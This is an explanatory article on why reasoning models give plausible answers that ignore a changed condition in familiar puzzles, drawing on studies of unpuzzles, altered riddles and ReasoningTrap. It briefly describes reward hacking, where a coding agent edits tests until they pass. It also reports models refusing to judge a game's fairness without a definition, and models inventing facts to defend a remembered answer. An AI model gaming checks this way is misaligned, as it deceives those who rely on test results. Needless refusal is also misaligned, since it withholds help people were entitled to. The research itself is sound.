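# Why reasoning models give plausible answers that ignore a key constraint

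## What it means to ignore a constraint

A language model ignores a constraint when its answer violates a condition in the prompt or an obvious requirement of the task. The answer usually reads well, and it is often a correct answer to a slightly different question.

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, which goes back to his *Liber Abaci* of 1202, shows the pattern. In the usual modern version, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month. Each new pair does the same, and no rabbit dies. The monthly counts of pairs are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, where each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it. But if the first pair is permanently infertile, there is still only one pair in the eighth month. A model that answers 21 has solved the usual puzzle instead of the changed one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes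 a model falling back on the Fibonacci sequence in this way.

A constraint is a fact, condition or instruction that rules out some otherwise acceptable answers. "Permanently infertile" is a stated constraint because it appears in the prompt, and it rules out 21, which would otherwise be fine. An unstated requirement is a constraint that the prompt does not mention but the goal implies. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs the car to be there, even if they don't say so.

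A cue is a salient detail of the prompt that pulls the model towards one answer. In the car wash question, the cue is the short distance. In the rabbit puzzle, it is the mention of pairs and months, which textbooks often print alongside the Fibonacci numbers. Following a cue usually works, because the Fibonacci sequence is the right answer to most questions about rabbit pairs and months, and most short trips are better on foot. The model goes wrong when it follows the cue even though a constraint rules out the answer the cue suggests.

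### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this for each token in the answer.

A language model receives a constraint as text in the prompt, and that text can affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that come after it. The rest of the prompt and what the network learned in training also affect those probabilities, and nothing checks the finished answer against the prompt. A sudoku program, by contrast, rejects any grid with two sevens in the same row because its author wrote that rule into the code.

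A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. It generates the trace token by token in the same loop as the answer, and the answer then depends on both the prompt and the trace. This can help a great deal. If the trace contains "the pair can never breed, so the count stays at one", the right answer becomes the natural continuation. The trace can also do harm. If it contains "so the pair cannot breed yet", the later tokens follow two conflicting descriptions of the rabbits, and the wrong one is closer to the answer.

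To build a reasoning model, developers first train a network to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, then tune it on instructions and good replies. They typically then use reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check, such as a number in mathematics or code that must pass tests. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at one problem, each with its own trace. The checker gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. A common method, group relative policy optimization, then adjusts the network to make the four attempts above the average more likely and the twelve below it less likely. Developers repeat this over a large collection of problems.

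Training recipes differ in what they reward. According to Jang and colleagues, the open project Open-Reasoner-Zero uses only a right-or-wrong reward, while the makers of another model, Satori-7B, add a reward for the reasoning process itself. With only the right-or-wrong reward, a trace that skips a condition and reaches the right number by luck gets the same reward as one that works the condition through.

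Many recent models can run with or without the trace. Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, was an early example in which the user chooses. The model writes its trace first when thinking is on and starts on its answer at once when thinking is off. Even without a separate trace, it can still show its working in the answer if the user asks. Comparing the two settings of one model isolates the effect of the trace better than comparing a reasoning model with the older model its developers started from, because those two models also differ in training.

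### Four failures that look alike from outside

This section uses two examples, the infertile rabbits and the one-line instruction "use no commas". In each case the user sees a wrong answer (21 pairs, or a paragraph with commas), and at least four different things could have caused it.

The constraint may have had no effect on the answer, even though it was in the prompt. If someone deleted "permanently infertile", the model would still give 21 with the same probability, and if someone deleted the comma rule, it would use commas just as often. The software that feeds text to the model may also have cut off the beginning of a long conversation, so that the model never received the rule.

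A constraint can also affect the model but be outweighed by something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the comma rule a model would put a comma after "red" in a list of colours with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the rule divides those odds by six, they fall to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6, so the model still uses a comma more often than not. A reader who sees only the comma cannot tell this from the first case, even though the rule had a substantial effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a paper on instructions that forbid a word, opens with a similar example, a request for the capital of France that rules out the word "Paris". In the rabbit puzzle, the corresponding failure is that "permanently infertile" makes the model more likely to answer "one pair", but the answer from the sequence remains more likely.

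A third possibility is that the model considers the constraint and then reinterprets or dismisses it. The condition appears in the trace, sometimes word for word, followed a few lines later by a reason why it cannot mean what it plainly means. "Permanently infertile" becomes "temporarily infertile", and the Fibonacci sequence then follows correctly. In the comma example, the model might decide that the user only wants short sentences, or that the rule was a mistake. Reasoning rigidity is the term for a model returning to a familiar solution even though its trace shows that it had understood the changed condition. Jang and colleagues introduced the term partly to distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model makes up false content. The rabbit answer need not contain any invented fact about rabbits or sequences, because the error lies in relying on a condition that the user did not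 set.

Last, the model may accept the constraint but carry it out badly. For example, it may write nine sentences without a comma and put one in the tenth, or open with "Sure, here is a text without commas", which itself contains a comma. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) has separate categories for such cases in tests that forbid a letter: a real attempt that slips, a restatement of the rule that contains the letter, and a refusal whose explanation contains it. An automatic checker counts all of them as violations, although a model that explains why it cannot comply has hardly ignored the rule. In the rabbit example, the equivalent error is a trace that correctly rules out all births but gives the answer as two, because it has counted rabbits instead of pairs.

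The line between the second and fourth failures is less sharp than this suggests. If the instruction divides the invented odds by a thousand, the chance of a comma at any one place falls to about 0.9 per cent, and by any ordinary standard the rule now governs the text. But if the reply has fifty places where a comma would be natural, and each is an independent draw, the chance of at least one comma is still about 36 per cent. A single comma could then count as either failure, because the constraint could have been outweighed once or accepted and then carried out badly. For a rule that applies at every word, the difference is one of degree. The rabbit condition is different because it has to outweigh competing influences only at the few points in the trace where the model works out the count.

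Researchers who sort real failures use similar lists. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on developers' instructions such as "reproduce the bug before you fix it". It labels failures "not perceived", "misunderstood", "deprioritized", "capability limitation" or "partial compliance", and has a sixth label for interference from the surrounding software. "Not perceived" corresponds roughly to the first failure above, "deprioritized" to the second and "misunderstood" to the third, while "capability limitation" and "partial compliance" correspond roughly to bad execution. *ANCHOR* warns that these labels are inferred afterwards from the text of the constraint and a judge's comments on the failure, and that nobody observed the cause. The same warning applies to every such list. A trace provides more evidence than an answer alone, but it is still text that the model produced,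 and it need not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Cases that belong elsewhere

Some wrong answers come from missing knowledge rather than an ignored constraint. In the rabbit puzzle, a model might lack the meaning of "infertile". One can easily check this by asking it, in a fresh conversation, whether an infertile pair can have young. If it answers correctly there but still gives 21 in the puzzle, it had the knowledge and did not use it. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of commonsense brainteasers, describes such errors as a failure to activate knowledge in context. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) apply the same distinction to the model's internal activity. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from that activity whether the constraint applies, and separately test whether this internal signal affects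 the model's choice.

Other questions have more than one defensible answer. If the puzzle had described the pair as "infertile at first", a model could reasonably assume that they breed later and answer with the Fibonacci numbers, adjusted for the delay. The word "permanently" rules out that assumption. The instruction "Use no commas" is clear for ordinary prose but less clear for a quotation that already contains a comma or for a number such as 10,000. A fair test has to leave out such ambiguous cases. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the question pairs for *The Model Says Walk*, they excluded every scenario in which both actions remained acceptable.

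The last related failure is deliberate violation, usually called reward hacking, in which a system breaks a rule because doing so raises its score. The standard example is a coding agent that is told to fix a program and leave the tests alone, but edits the tests until they pass. This violation benefits the system because the edited tests pass, whereas the answer of 21 rabbit pairs gets no credit from anyone who checks it. Evidence that a violation was deliberate comes from a reasoning trace in which the model treats the rule as an obstacle to get around, or from behaviour that changes when the incentive does. Without such evidence, carelessness is the explanation that assumes less.

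### Why a fluent answer is no evidence

A well-organised explanation is weak evidence that a language model took in the question. Training on next-token prediction makes coherent text the default, even when the constraint had no influence on it. People tend to read coherence as a sign of understanding because that is often a fair guess with a human author, who would find it hard to write a page of coherent argument about a problem without reading it properly. The familiar wrong answer may even be smoother than the right one, since the training data contains so many good explanations of the Fibonacci sequence and so few of a rabbit population that never changes.

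The usual definitions of failure do not help much here. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. The answer of 21 pairs can come with a coherent derivation, it is plainly about the rabbits, and its statements about the sequence are true. A reader has to go back to the prompt to find the error.

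Mentioning the constraint is only slightly better evidence. An answer can begin "since the pair is infertile" and then count births, and a trace can contain a careful paragraph on infertility that has no effect on the final number. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls a reasoning step decorative if removing it leaves the answer unchanged (the title uses "rigidity" in a different sense from that of Jang and colleagues). Scoring only the final answer is not enough either. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple object that this common practice gives no insight into the structure or quality of the trace.

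Saying that a model used a constraint means that its answer would have been different if the constraint had been different. A single answer, even a correct one, cannot show this. The rabbit puzzle needs two prompts, one with the infertile pair and one with a fertile pair. The correct answer for the eighth month is 1 for the infertile pair and 21 for the fertile pair. A model that answers every rabbit puzzle as if it contained a trick would get the first right and the second wrong.

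## Familiar problems with one condition changed

The infertile rabbit puzzle is an example of a common test. Researchers take a puzzle that a model has probably seen many times, change one condition so that the answer changes, and check whether the model gives the old answer. Giving the old answer, in this case 21, is more informative than other mistakes because an ordinary slip would rarely produce that number.

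Researchers also test the model on the original puzzle, since a model that fails both versions may simply be bad at puzzles. Some add a third version, which moves the altered puzzle to an unfamiliar setting to check that the model can do the new reasoning at all. In most of these studies, the edit makes the problem easier, often trivial, so difficulty is a poor explanation for failure. Two prompts that differ by one small edit that changes the answer form a minimal pair, and a later section covers this method.

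People show a similar failure, called the Einstellung effect, in which earlier experience gets in the way of solving a new problem. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out water with three jars. They could solve a series of problems by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. They then had to measure 25 units using jars that held 28, 76 and 3 units. The practised method leaves 42 units. Filling the first jar and pouring off enough to fill the third leaves 25, but many people who had practised the longer method failed to see this.

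Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on language models in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, using 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort sixteen clues into four groups, and the setters plant misleading clues. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro but has no group for historical figures. Churchill belongs with animals from adverts and Castro with gay villages. GPT-4 did significantly worse than the show's contestants, and adding more solved examples to the prompt did not help. These results are old, as the models date from March 2023. The misleading clues were also in the puzzles themselves, whereas the later studies rely on misleading cues from the model's training.

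### How far accuracy falls

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, July 2025) presents 97 well-known puzzles along with trivialised versions called unpuzzles. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

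The answer is no, and the proof takes some thought. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. For remainders after division by three, adding two is the same as subtracting one, so all three remainders shift together. They start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always remain different. A single colour is impossible because it would need two counts of zero, which have equal remainders.

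The unpuzzle changes the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after fifteen meetings all 47 are maroon.

Every model did better on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79.4% of the puzzles and 17.5% of the unpuzzles. The gap was smaller for reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 went from 86.7% to 59.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. (The paper's text gives a range of gaps from 9.1 to 54 points, but its own table gives 13 to 62.)

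Two other studies from 2025 found drops of similar size or larger. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level. In one original, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the originals and 22.7% on the altered problems, and o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. The average drop across all the models was 52 points. Some of that comes from 32 text problems that have no solution, where a model has to depart from its usual pattern of giving an answer. But these problems make up only a fifth of the set, so they account for at most 20 of the 52 points.

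*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best models were close to perfect on the classics. On the altered versions, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The title names the typical error, in which a model confidently reproduces a remembered solution that no longer fits.

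### Copied solutions

A low score alone does not show that a model was answering the old puzzle, so four annotators read the unpuzzle solutions for Malek and colleagues and marked any assumption or step wrongly carried over from the original. They found these errors in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the worst cases, the model gave almost exactly the old solution and got the answer wrong, which happened 40 times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 22 times with o1 and 20 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The annotators left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1 because these often returned only a final answer.

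In one case, o1 copied the original answer to the Linda problem, a famous test by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The original describes Linda as a bright, outspoken woman with a history of activism, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option because it fits the description, but two facts together can never be more probable than either one alone. The unpuzzle shortens the second option to say only that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and adds that fact to the description, so the second option is plainly right. The o1 model recognised the Linda problem, explained the rule about combinations and chose the bank teller.

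The chameleon puzzle shows that a copied solution can also end in a right answer. On the version with 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, o1 went through the argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the answer was yes. This does not follow, because something else could still make an all-maroon island impossible. o1 never gave the one-line solution, which is to pair off the purples and the yellows. An automatic grader that checks only for "yes" would have given its answer full marks.

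Models sometimes make false claims to justify the answer to the original problem. In a familiar riddle, a condemned man must choose between three deadly rooms. He picks the one with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues shortened this to three days in one version. A model still chose the lions and claimed that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone, although wild lions often go that long between meals.

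### Other reasons for a wrong answer

To check whether the models could do the easy reasoning at all, Malek and colleagues had o1 and a Gemini model rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings with the same logic. The chameleon puzzle, for example, became one about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, where two fans of different teams who meet both switch to the third team. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, DeepSeek-R1 from 67% to 73% and o3 from 75% to 80%. So the models could often do the reasoning, but were more likely to answer wrongly when the question resembled the famous puzzle.

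The way the team built the two sets makes this contrast look larger than it is. The instructions asked writers to check that large models failed an unpuzzle, and to try another edit if they didn't, whereas the team kept a rewritten version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. GPT-4o wrote none of the rewrites, so its gain of 19 points is still hard to dismiss. The evidence that the familiar wording held o3 back is thin, because o3 gained only about three problems out of 64 and, on this smaller set, did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the original puzzles (75% against 73%).

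A model may also treat the changed condition as a typo and answer a corrected version of the question. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a line saying that the problem was correct as written and should be taken literally. On the altered problems, o1 rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 22.7% to 26.3%. The average gain was about five points, compared with the 52-point drop from the ordinary problems to the altered ones. The line also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the ordinary problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording and would, for instance, refuse to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a longer prompt that banned memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, and five open models gained between 5 and 10 points.

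These results suggest that correcting supposed typos explains only a small part of the problem. They aren't conclusive, because an instruction to read literally is another constraint that a model can ignore.

Some altered puzzles are worded so oddly that a model may reasonably correct them. In one classic puzzle, three ants sit on the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. Two of the eight combinations avoid a collision, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one of them said it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Many careful people would make the same correction, so these answers are weak evidence that the models ignored the changed condition.

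To reduce such doubts, the same team rewrote 43 of the more open-ended versions so that only a few answers were possible. In one, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot day of heavy rain. The man is soaked, but the dog crosses without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. "How did the dog do it?" has many possible answers, so the team instead asked whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. The heat makes ice unlikely, and a bald dog has no fur to get wet. A closed question like this is much easier to mark fairly, but it includes the right idea, so a correct choice doesn't show that the model would have found that idea unaided.

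### Riddles with the trick removed

The most detailed comparison is *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026). Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick was no longer needed. They call the results "riddle riddles".

The paper's opening example is a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The dates don't work if both Fridays are days of the week. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is nothing to explain. A model that still brings up the horse has reacted to the question's resemblance to a riddle.

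The horse answer could still be right, since a cowboy could ride a horse named Friday and leave on a Monday. The new wording makes the trick unnecessary but doesn't rule it out, so this pair shows a needless trick more than a broken condition. (The pair in the actual experiment has him arrive on Sunday and stay one night, with the same twist.) Fascendini and colleagues had registered a plan to accept one answer per question, but while scoring they found that several questions allowed a second. For their main results, they accepted any listed alternative that works, including the horse. The main pattern also holds when only one answer per question is accepted.

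In other pairs, the changed condition more clearly rules out the familiar answer. Two fathers and two sons can catch three fish and take one each if they are a grandfather, his son and his grandson. If they catch four fish and still take one each, a family of three no longer fits. Similarly, "a piano" is the answer to "What has keys but can't open locks?" but is wrong when "can't" is changed to "can".

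Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, in separate conversations, giving one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer was right and whether it used a trick or a literal reading. Its judgements agreed well with those of a person who also judged 240 of the answers. On average, the models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The last column of the table gives the results of a memory test, which the next part explains.

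| Model | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
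| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Of the wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% used a trick where a literal reading was enough. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on real riddles and the worst on altered ones, used a trick on about 78% of the altered questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly adapted to the change, using a trick on about 3%. Every model except Gemini used one on more than a third.

People showed the reverse pattern. The researchers gave 100 adults at Princeton three real riddles and three altered ones each, on paper and without a time limit. The participants got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, and used a trick on only 11.6% of the altered ones. Taking the riddle literally caused 57.6% of their errors on the real ones.

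The models' higher score on the real riddles may be largely due to familiarity, because the researchers threw out the few answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles they could recite. The comparison on altered riddles, 80.5% for people against 50.7% for models, matters more, though people had some advantages there. They saw both kinds of question in one sitting and could notice that some were ordinary, whereas each model saw every question on its own. People also had no time limit.

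Expecting a trick is arguably reasonable, because text in the form of a riddle nearly always has one. One altered question asks how a girl is using a book that she is holding open and reading, which few people would ask without a trick in mind. Fascendini and colleagues grant that the habit may be statistically rational but reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick. Their reply seems right, because the altered questions sounded just as odd to the people, yet both they and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of them correctly.

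### Does memorisation cause the error?

If models are recalling the old answer, then the better a model remembers a riddle, the worse it should do on the altered version. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the original text. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models could recite the riddle about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears (an echo), but there were some riddles that no model could recite.

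Better recall of a riddle went with higher accuracy on that riddle and lower accuracy on its altered version. For each standard deviation increase in recall, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. With recall one standard deviation higher, an 85% chance of solving the original would become 89%, and a 50% chance of solving the altered version would become about 43%. Both effects are modest, but their opposite directions are hard to explain without memory. If some models were just worse at reasoning, or some riddles just harder, one would expect lower accuracy on both versions.

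*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, June 2026) tested models on famous probability paradoxes, keeping the mathematics but changing the story. The models were nearly perfect on most of the famous versions, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the story was unfamiliar. The real effect may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognised the original paradox despite the new story.

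Still, memorization cannot be the whole cause. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same share of the riddles, yet one got 34.6% of the altered versions right and the other 86.0%, so something else must affect whether a model applies what it has memorized. The recitation test is also an indirect measure, since it checks for the text of the question, not the answer. Qwen3.5 could recite only one of the 30 riddles, but it paraphrased many of them closely and solved 73.5%, so it had presumably memorized many of the answers without the exact wording of the riddles.

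So memorisation very likely contributes to the error, and recall of the original makes the error more common without making it inevitable.

### Results with thinking on

Fascendini and colleagues say that none of their models had thinking on. They switched it off for Qwen3.5, whose long traces kept hitting a time limit, and left the other models at their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does some thinking by default, that could explain why the model did so much better than the rest. Either way, the experiment does not show how GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would handle the altered riddles with thinking on.

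Studies from 2025 give mixed results on whether reasoning helps. Among the 149 altered puzzles of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. Because o3 and GPT-4o are different models, this gap may not come from reasoning alone. Yan and colleagues tested two models with thinking on and off and found almost no benefit on altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with thinking on and 26.8% with it off, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% and 21.4%. Thinking raised scores on the original problems by about 3 points for Claude and 8 for Gemini, so in early 2025 it helped these two models with familiar problems but left them about as likely to miss the change. The next section covers ReasoningTrap, a test set that Jang and colleagues used to examine what such reasoning traces contain.

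Newer models seem to get more out of thinking. Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of configurations, with thinking on and off, on 50 textbook exercises in probability and 20 problems where intuition tends to mislead. Average accuracy was 96% on the exercises and 59% on the misleading problems. Thinking made little difference on the exercises but raised accuracy considerably on the misleading problems, except with Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored highest on the misleading problems, at 84%. This is encouraging, but most of those 20 problems are not familiar puzzles with a changed condition, so the score is weak evidence about this error. Like all the results in this section, it also predates the models of late 2026.

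One of the 20 does fit the design exactly. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, revealing the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

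There are three equally likely starting positions:

- If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host can only show the ordinary one.
- If it hides the car, the host has two sheep to choose from and shows the ordinary one half the time.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it, so this case is out.

The first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, so keeping the door wins two times out of three. The contestant should keep the door, but several models gave switching as the answer.

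## Conditions noticed in the reasoning and then set aside

When a model answers 21 to the infertile rabbit puzzle, only its trace can help show whether it missed the word "infertile" or registered it and counted births anyway. The second case is reasoning rigidity. Jang and colleagues also distinguish rigidity from prompt brittleness, in which small changes in wording make a model's answers unstable. A rigid model keeps the same answer even when a change in the question should alter it.

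ReasoningTrap, a test set released in May 2025, measures rigidity with 84 mathematics problems that have an added condition and 80 altered puzzles. Each reasoning model tested was paired with a "base" model, either an ordinary chat model or the same model with thinking off.

Thirty-four of the mathematics problems come from AIME, an American school competition, and 50 come from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard collection of competition problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each of 220 originals. A stronger model removed variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest. In one original, Zou and Chou run six races, and whoever wins a race has a 2/3 chance of winning the next. Zou wins the first, and the question is how likely he is to win exactly five of the six. In the variant, they run a single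 race, Zou wins it, and the question is how likely he is to win exactly one race out of one.

The puzzles are variations on ten well-known ideas. In one, a parking attendant has to make room for a new car in a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces. The puzzle resembles Hilbert's hotel, where every room is taken and each guest has to move one room along, but here the attendant can just point to an empty space.

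### Three scores

Each model answered every question 16 times in the main experiment. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of attempts with the right final answer.

The perception score is the share of attempts in which the model seems to have noticed the condition. GPT-4o-mini judges this by reading the question, the correct solution and the first 15 paragraphs of the model's output, then answering true or false.

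The third score, p-pass@1, is accuracy among only the attempts that passed the judge:

p-pass@1 = (attempts that are both perceived and correct) ÷ (attempts that are perceived)

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the rabbit puzzle. The judge finds the infertility condition in the reasoning of eight attempts, and two of those eight end in the right answer. One of the other two attempts is also right, perhaps by luck. Accuracy is 3/10 and the perception score is 8/10. p-pass@1 is 2/8, or 25%, because it only counts attempts where the judge found the condition. The six attempts that included the condition but gave the wrong answer are the candidates for reasoning rigidity.

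A model with a higher p-pass@1 is not necessarily better. If one model perceives the condition in five attempts out of ten and gets four of those right, its p-pass@1 is 80%. A model that perceives the condition in all ten attempts and gets five right has a p-pass@1 of only 50%, although it both perceived the condition and answered correctly more often. Plain accuracy should therefore be reported alongside p-pass@1.

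### Better perception, worse answers

The cleanest comparisons are the four models that can run with thinking on or off. In both settings, the prompt told them to reason step by step. These are their results on the 80 puzzles:

| Model | Perceived, thinking off | Perceived, thinking on | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 96.3% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
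| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% | 97.4% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 94.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B perceived the condition more often but answered correctly far less often, and its p-pass@1 fell from 74.3% to 38.3%. The model perceived the condition but still answered incorrectly in about 22% of all attempts with thinking off and about 59% with thinking on. These figures are the perception score multiplied by the share of perceived attempts that went wrong, and they are approximate because the calculation treats the published averages as if all the attempts were pooled. If the model had merely misread the puzzles more often, the results would not show this pattern.

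On the altered AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell, from 43.4% to 29.6%, but so did its perception score, from 90.8% to 76.8%. Calculated the same way, the share of attempts that were perceived but wrong barely changed, from about 50% to 51%. Nearly all the extra errors came in attempts where the judge found no sign of the condition. Based on the judge's assessments, thinking made this model set noticed conditions aside more often in the puzzles, but not in the AIME problems.

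Some reasoning models did not follow the general decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed on the puzzles and lost about 6 points on the AIME problems, which is within the margin of error. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the Qwen2.5-32B family, scored 38.4% on the puzzles against 30.2% for its base model. Its perception score rose from 73.0% to 97.7%, while its p-pass@1 was about level at 39.1% against 40.9%. It solved more puzzles because it noticed the condition more often, not because it was better at acting on the condition once noticed. Two other reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B also beat their base model in plain accuracy on the AIME problems, although their p-pass@1 was lower. The claim that reasoning models do worse is therefore better supported for p-pass@1 than for plain accuracy.

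### What the traces contain

Jang and colleagues sort the contaminated traces into three patterns. In the first, which they call interpretation overload, the model considers many readings of a plain sentence and drifts between them. One altered problem says that Alice knows a red card will be revealed and must guess its colour beforehand, and asks for the expected number of correct guesses, which is one. The original is a harder card-guessing problem, and reasoning models reintroduced some of its complexity by assuming there were two cards. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, use the same question to illustrate two failures. One trace runs past 13,000 tokens of formulas and double-checking before it reaches the trivial answer, and the other falls back on a deck of 52 cards.

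The second pattern is input distrust, in which the model treats part of the prompt as a typo, a translation mistake or some other slip. The clearest example involves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The prompt included the words "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", but the model treated them as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

The third pattern is partial attention to the instruction, usually to its later or more striking part. The three patterns are useful descriptions, but they overlap. An altered AIME problem specifies that z is a positive real number, but models took z to be a complex number of modulus 4. This seems to fit the third pattern, because the models used one part of the problem's description of z and ignored another. It could also count as reinterpretation. Likewise, changing "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile"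 in the rabbit puzzle is both reinterpretation and a form of distrust.

To follow the old solution through a trace, the team used a measure they call the contamination ratio. It works in four steps:

1. Split the trace into paragraphs at the blank lines.
2. Turn each paragraph into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. Do the same for the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one.
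3. Compare each paragraph with both solutions by cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction.
4. Count the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution.

If a trace on the rabbit puzzle has ten paragraphs and three of them are closer to the Fibonacci solution, the ratio is 30%.

Accuracy among the perceived attempts hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, and then dropped steeply. So a model can follow the old solution for a fair amount of its trace and still recover. When the more advanced reasoning models answered wrongly, the ratio also tended to grow towards the end of the trace. Models without long traces showed no consistent trend.

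Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a broader form of this problem in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, which examined failures on a selected set of hard mathematics problems. In 89% of those failures, the model committed to a wrong step early, and none of its later checks or alternative attempts corrected the mistake.

The contamination ratio is a rough measure. A paragraph such as "this looks like the Fibonacci puzzle, but the pair can never breed" rejects the old solution but may well be closer to it in wording. A trace that ends in the old answer will also contain more of the old solution, so the steep drop above 40% does not show what started the error.

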